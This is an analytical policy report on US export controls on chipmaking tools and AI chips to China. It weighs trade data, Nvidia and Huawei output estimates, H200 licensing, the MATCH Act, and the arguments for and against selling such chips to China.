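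The timing suggests that much of the rise was a rush to buy before allied governments tightened their own rules. Bonnet and colleagues found that the increase was small at first and grew after about eight months. Japan's controls on SME took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. Hayakawa found that Dutch exports to China fell by about 60 percent when the US controls began, then nearly quadrupled from April 2023 compared with the preceding months. Japanese exports also jumped in April. US policy contributed to this rush because Washington was pressing both governments to act. However, a Chinese fab that bought a Dutch machine early was not necessarily buying it instead of an American one.

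Bonnet and colleagues also checked whether goods were reaching China through Southeast Asia. US exports of chips and SME to the region did not change significantly. Other countries' SME exports there rose by 21 to 36 percent. That increase could reflect either rerouting to China or new fabs in Southeast Asia, but the study did not track the goods beyond the region.

### Did American toolmakers lose sales to rivals?

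Some critics argue that unilateral US controls handed American toolmakers' Chinese business to foreign competitors. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many of the parts that restricted Chinese toolmakers can no longer buy from the United States. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours much stricter controls, agrees that American firms face tighter limits than their rivals. It found that ASML and Tokyo Electron had substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as US controls tightened. Japan and the Netherlands have not imposed restrictions as broad as the US Entity List's.

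The trade studies are weaker evidence for this argument than their headline numbers make them appear, because they classify exports by country. An Applied Materials machine built in Singapore counts as a gain for a foreign supplier. Much of the EU's increase probably came from ASML's lithography machines, which American companies don't make. According to the committee, Chinese customers bought most of the immersion lithography systems ASML sold in 2024, which were the most advanced systems it could still sell to China.

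Tokyo Electron is a better comparison because it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. It earned more than 40 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue in China, while the three American firms each earned more than 30 percent. This difference is consistent with the American firms having lost some sales, but the companies sell different mixes of products and may have earned different shares of their revenue in China before the controls. Sales by type of tool, before and after October 2022, would be much stronger evidence.

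The opposing view is that Chinese demand was strong enough to keep American sales high despite the controls. The $19 billion in revenue supports this view. Many purchases remained legal because unrestricted fabs could still buy equipment for older chips, including tools that also work for advanced ones. BIS also granted licences for some sales to SMIC after adding it to the Entity List. The committee suspects that Lam replaced some sales to restricted companies with sales to newer firms that the government had not yet listed.

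Both views can be partly right, since a company can lose market share while its revenue grows. American toolmakers' Chinese business did not collapse, but they might have sold more without the controls. They may also recover some lost Chinese sales elsewhere. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if China could not expand, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", and KLA's chief executive made a similar point. But toolmakers have reason to reassure investors, and the owner of a fab in another country might choose a different supplier.

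### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gap between US and allied controls. It would cover some older but still important chipmaking machines, as well as components and shipments to leading Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions on sales and servicing. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

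The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026, but its chances had improved. Two days earlier Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. Negotiators had already softened the rules on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted tools in China rather than being banned from doing so.

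The Dutch government wants Congress to remove the measure from the defence bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it." JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). American toolmakers could gain from facing the same rules as Tokyo Electron, but they would lose sales wherever the law restricted equipment they can still sell to China.

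## What do the export values reveal about China's AI computing power?

Export values are a poor guide to how much compute China has. The same dollar can buy very different amounts of processing power, and most AI chips reach China without appearing in US export data. Chipmaking tools add compute only later, when Chinese fabs use them to make chips. Company accounts and production estimates, which cover some of what export data miss, suggest that in 2026 Huawei added far more to China's compute than licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 did, though Huawei's total output was still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

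### What a billion dollars buys

US rules score a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. Dividing another chip's score by 16,000 gives its compute in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses this measure to compare Nvidia with Huawei. It puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has no authoritative price.

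| $1 billion of | Price each | Number | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 25,000 | About 84,000 |
| Nvidia H200, late 2025 | About $37,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Nvidia H200, October 2026 | About $110,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 (assumed) | 83,000 | Under 25,000 |
| Washing-machine controllers | $0.50 | 2 billion | Practically none |

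The H200 prices come from mainland China's unofficial market. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that by the end of October sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That covers the whole server, so the chips alone would cost somewhat less. The H20 row is even rougher. Nvidia doesn't publish a price, so $12,000 is only an illustration, and the compute figure is a ceiling because a data-centre chip had to score below 4,800 to avoid the October 2023 controls.

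All six purchases would look the same in a table of export values. The two H200 rows also show that a shortage can triple a shipment's value without adding any compute.

Running a finished AI model, known as inference, often depends more on how fast the chip can read from its memory than on how fast it can calculate. The B300 does more than three times as many calculations per dollar as the 950DT, but the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's lead is probably larger in practice than in hardware specifications, because its software is more mature and keeps the chips busier.

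### Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, outside the reach of US export statistics, so Nvidia's China revenue is a better starting point. The policy analyst Gregory Allen cites more than $9 billion for the year after October 2022. Nvidia's accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, give larger totals for customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong:

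| Fiscal year ending | China revenue | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Main AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20 percent | A800 and H800, until the October 2023 controls |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19 percent | H20 |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9 percent | H20, until April 2025 |

Revenue from China doubled in the second of these years, but the computing power that Chinese companies bought may have grown much less. The A800 and H800 had about as much processing power as the A100 and H100, but the H20, which replaced them, had less than a third of the H800's.

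The accounts are also an imperfect measure of China's AI computing power. Their China revenue includes gaming cards and networking equipment as well as AI chips. They assign revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, so a chip that ByteDance installs in a Malaysian data centre counts as China revenue.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, had just argued that these sales broke existing restrictions on supplying Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government began granting H20 licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. By the time Nvidia published its annual report, it had made only about $60 million under those licences, according to its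 *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Nearly all of that year's $19.7 billion must therefore have come from other sales, such as H20s shipped before April, gaming cards, and chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

### How many H200s reached China?

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and buyers must screen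 anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Actual deliveries were far smaller:

- On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
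- On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong, according to TNW's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.
- By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each.
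- By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's sources.

There were therefore probably tens of thousands of the chips in mainland China by late 2026. The main obstacle was Beijing, which held back approval for large imports because it did not want to depend more on American technology. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the chips, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

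The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. If the whole stockpile had come from those sales, each chip would have cost about $4,000, roughly a tenth of the late-2025 price in the table. At the late-2025 price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 H200s. Either the stockpile is much smaller than AsiaOne's sources believe, or it includes chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as revenue or that buyers got some other way.

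### Do the H200s appear in US trade data?

US export values should include the chips sold to China under the new licensing policy, because the policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. BIS still refuses by default to license shipments to China from other countries. But an updated version of Khan's chip series would probably omit these chips, because the series uses only headings 8541 and 8542. The 25 percent duty on the chips applies to three tariff codes for computers and computer parts (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30), according to Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*.

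The overall trade totals provide a rough check. US exports of all goods to Hong Kong came to $6.2 billion in August and September 2026 combined, according to FRED's *U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to Hong Kong* (2026). Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales could fit within that total, but 600,000 H200s could not, since they would be worth about $22 billion at late-2025 prices. Shipments of 600,000 are still possible, because some chips may have left in October, and exporters who expected them to end up on the mainland should have listed China as the destination. The Hong Kong totals aren't broken down by product, so we can't confirm that they include any H200s.

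Weaker chips that need no licence don't have to pass through an American laboratory. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than Nvidia's China revenue in any of the three years above. If Nvidia fills the orders from Asian factories, none of their value will appear in US export data.

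### Smuggled and rented chips

Some of China's computing power is missing from both customs data and Nvidia's China revenue. If a smuggler buys chips through a company in a third country, Nvidia counts the sale as revenue from that country. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US controls cover, for more than 20 million yuan. Prices like these show that some banned chips reach China and that buyers want more, but they don't show how many arrive.

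Licensed chips can also reach unauthorized users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and that it is very hard for outsiders to verify how anyone in China uses the chips.

Customs data don't include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Nvidia's China revenue can exclude it too. If a Singaporean firm owns the servers, Nvidia records a sale to a Singaporean customer.

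### Imported tools and China's own toolmakers

China can also get compute by importing tools and making its own AI chips. The dollar value of these tools is an even weaker guide to compute. An etching tool exported in 2021 may still be in use in 2026, and may have been used to make phone chips in all those years. One missing type of machine can also limit what a fab produces, however much the fab has spent on the others.

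In July 2025, CSET published an analysis of how far Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had caught up. It calculated each country's share of the world market from revenue that companies reported to the research firm TechInsights, which filled gaps with public information and modelling.

| Type of tool | United States, 2024 | Japan, 2024 | Netherlands, 2024 | China, 2024 | Change in China's share since 2019 |
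|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 59% | 29% | – | 11% | +9 points |
| Deposition | 61% | 15% | 11% | 7% | +6 points |
| Wafer polishing | 60% | – | – | Almost 11% in 2023 | +8 points |
| Advanced packaging | 65% | 15% | – | 7% | +4 points |
| Lithography | – | 17% | 79% | At most 4% | Almost none |

Lithography is China's weakest segment. Its main lithography firm, SMEE, has 4 percent of the market even for i-line tools, an older type that fabs use for less advanced chips. Chinese firms also have less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips. Their most striking gains are in simpler or smaller markets. For example, China is tied with Japan for the lead in dry stripping tools, but that market was worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

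These shares measure toolmakers' worldwide sales. CSET says its data do not identify where each sale took place, so they can't show how much American equipment Chinese fabs bought. But they help explain why the value of US tool exports is a weak guide to China's AI chip production. American firms are strongest in etching and deposition, while the scarcest machines come from the Netherlands.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, an online tool from CSET's data platform, uses the same figures for 2019 to 2024. Neither publication extends Khan's export series beyond 2019.

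### How much compute does Huawei produce?

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei was preparing an AI chip, the Ascend 910C, to challenge Nvidia in China. CSET's *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions* (2024) notes that the article cited a CSET data snapshot on Huawei's chips. A later teardown of the 910C found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had built up stocks of foreign parts in 2024 and 2025, partly through smuggling. Since these parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, they would not have appeared in the value of US exports to China.

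Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range puts Huawei's compute output in 2026 at 6 percent of Nvidia's. The estimate covers only Huawei, so China's total output is somewhat higher.

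The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch worked out how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that the Chinese firm CXMT can make in volume.
- 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use HBM from CXMT and another Chinese company, XMC.
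- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

About a third of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch assumes the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's compute output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. These estimates are based partly on press reports of Huawei's plans, and the split between memory sources is uncertain.

Huawei's other problem is making the processors. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. A larger die is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and Huawei seems to have made the Ascend 950's dies smaller because of SMIC's defect rate. Its two processor dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each of the two in the 910C.

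### Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

One argument for selling chips to China is that the revenue pays for American research. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the H200 route, Kessler said in its press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". For Nvidia the sums are now fairly small. It spent 8.6 percent of its revenue on research and development in the year to January 2026. At that rate, its $19.7 billion of China revenue would have paid for about $1.7 billion of the $18.6 billion it spent. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre AI chips to China. The $2.4 billion it then earned from licensed chips is about 2 percent of that forecast.

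Opponents can add that when chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell most of them to other buyers. Supporters can reply that the rule already protects American customers, and that money Chinese companies don't spend on Nvidia chips may go to Huawei and pay for its research. The funding argument is stronger for American toolmakers, which earn more than 30 percent of their revenue in China and would find those customers harder to replace.

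The main argument against selling AI chips to China is that it gives the country computing power it can't make for itself. One million H200s, the most the Institute for Progress thinks the rule could allow, would provide more processing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output. The 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of that output. The roughly 65,000 implied by Nvidia's revenue would equal only about 7 percent of it, so the danger has so far been mostly potential.

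Supporters answer that the H200 is an older design and that China still can't legally buy Blackwell chips or their successors. But Tom's Hardware points out that selling older chips in quantity could defeat the purpose of the controls if they are powerful enough to narrow the gap in compute.

Supporters also hope sales will keep China dependent on American technology. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for chip independence. A company that builds its models around Nvidia's software has less reason to switch to Huawei, and Huawei loses customers who would help it improve.

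Beijing appears to share this analysis and has acted to prevent the dependence. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s, reportedly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. If that policy holds, China will use American chips for training, where its own are weakest, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei.

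The memory shortage further weakens the dependence argument for now. If Huawei can't make more chips, whatever the demand, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's compute without replacing a Huawei chip. That could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch expects Nvidia's HBM supply to be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. As that gap narrows, American sales would become more likely to take business from Huawei.
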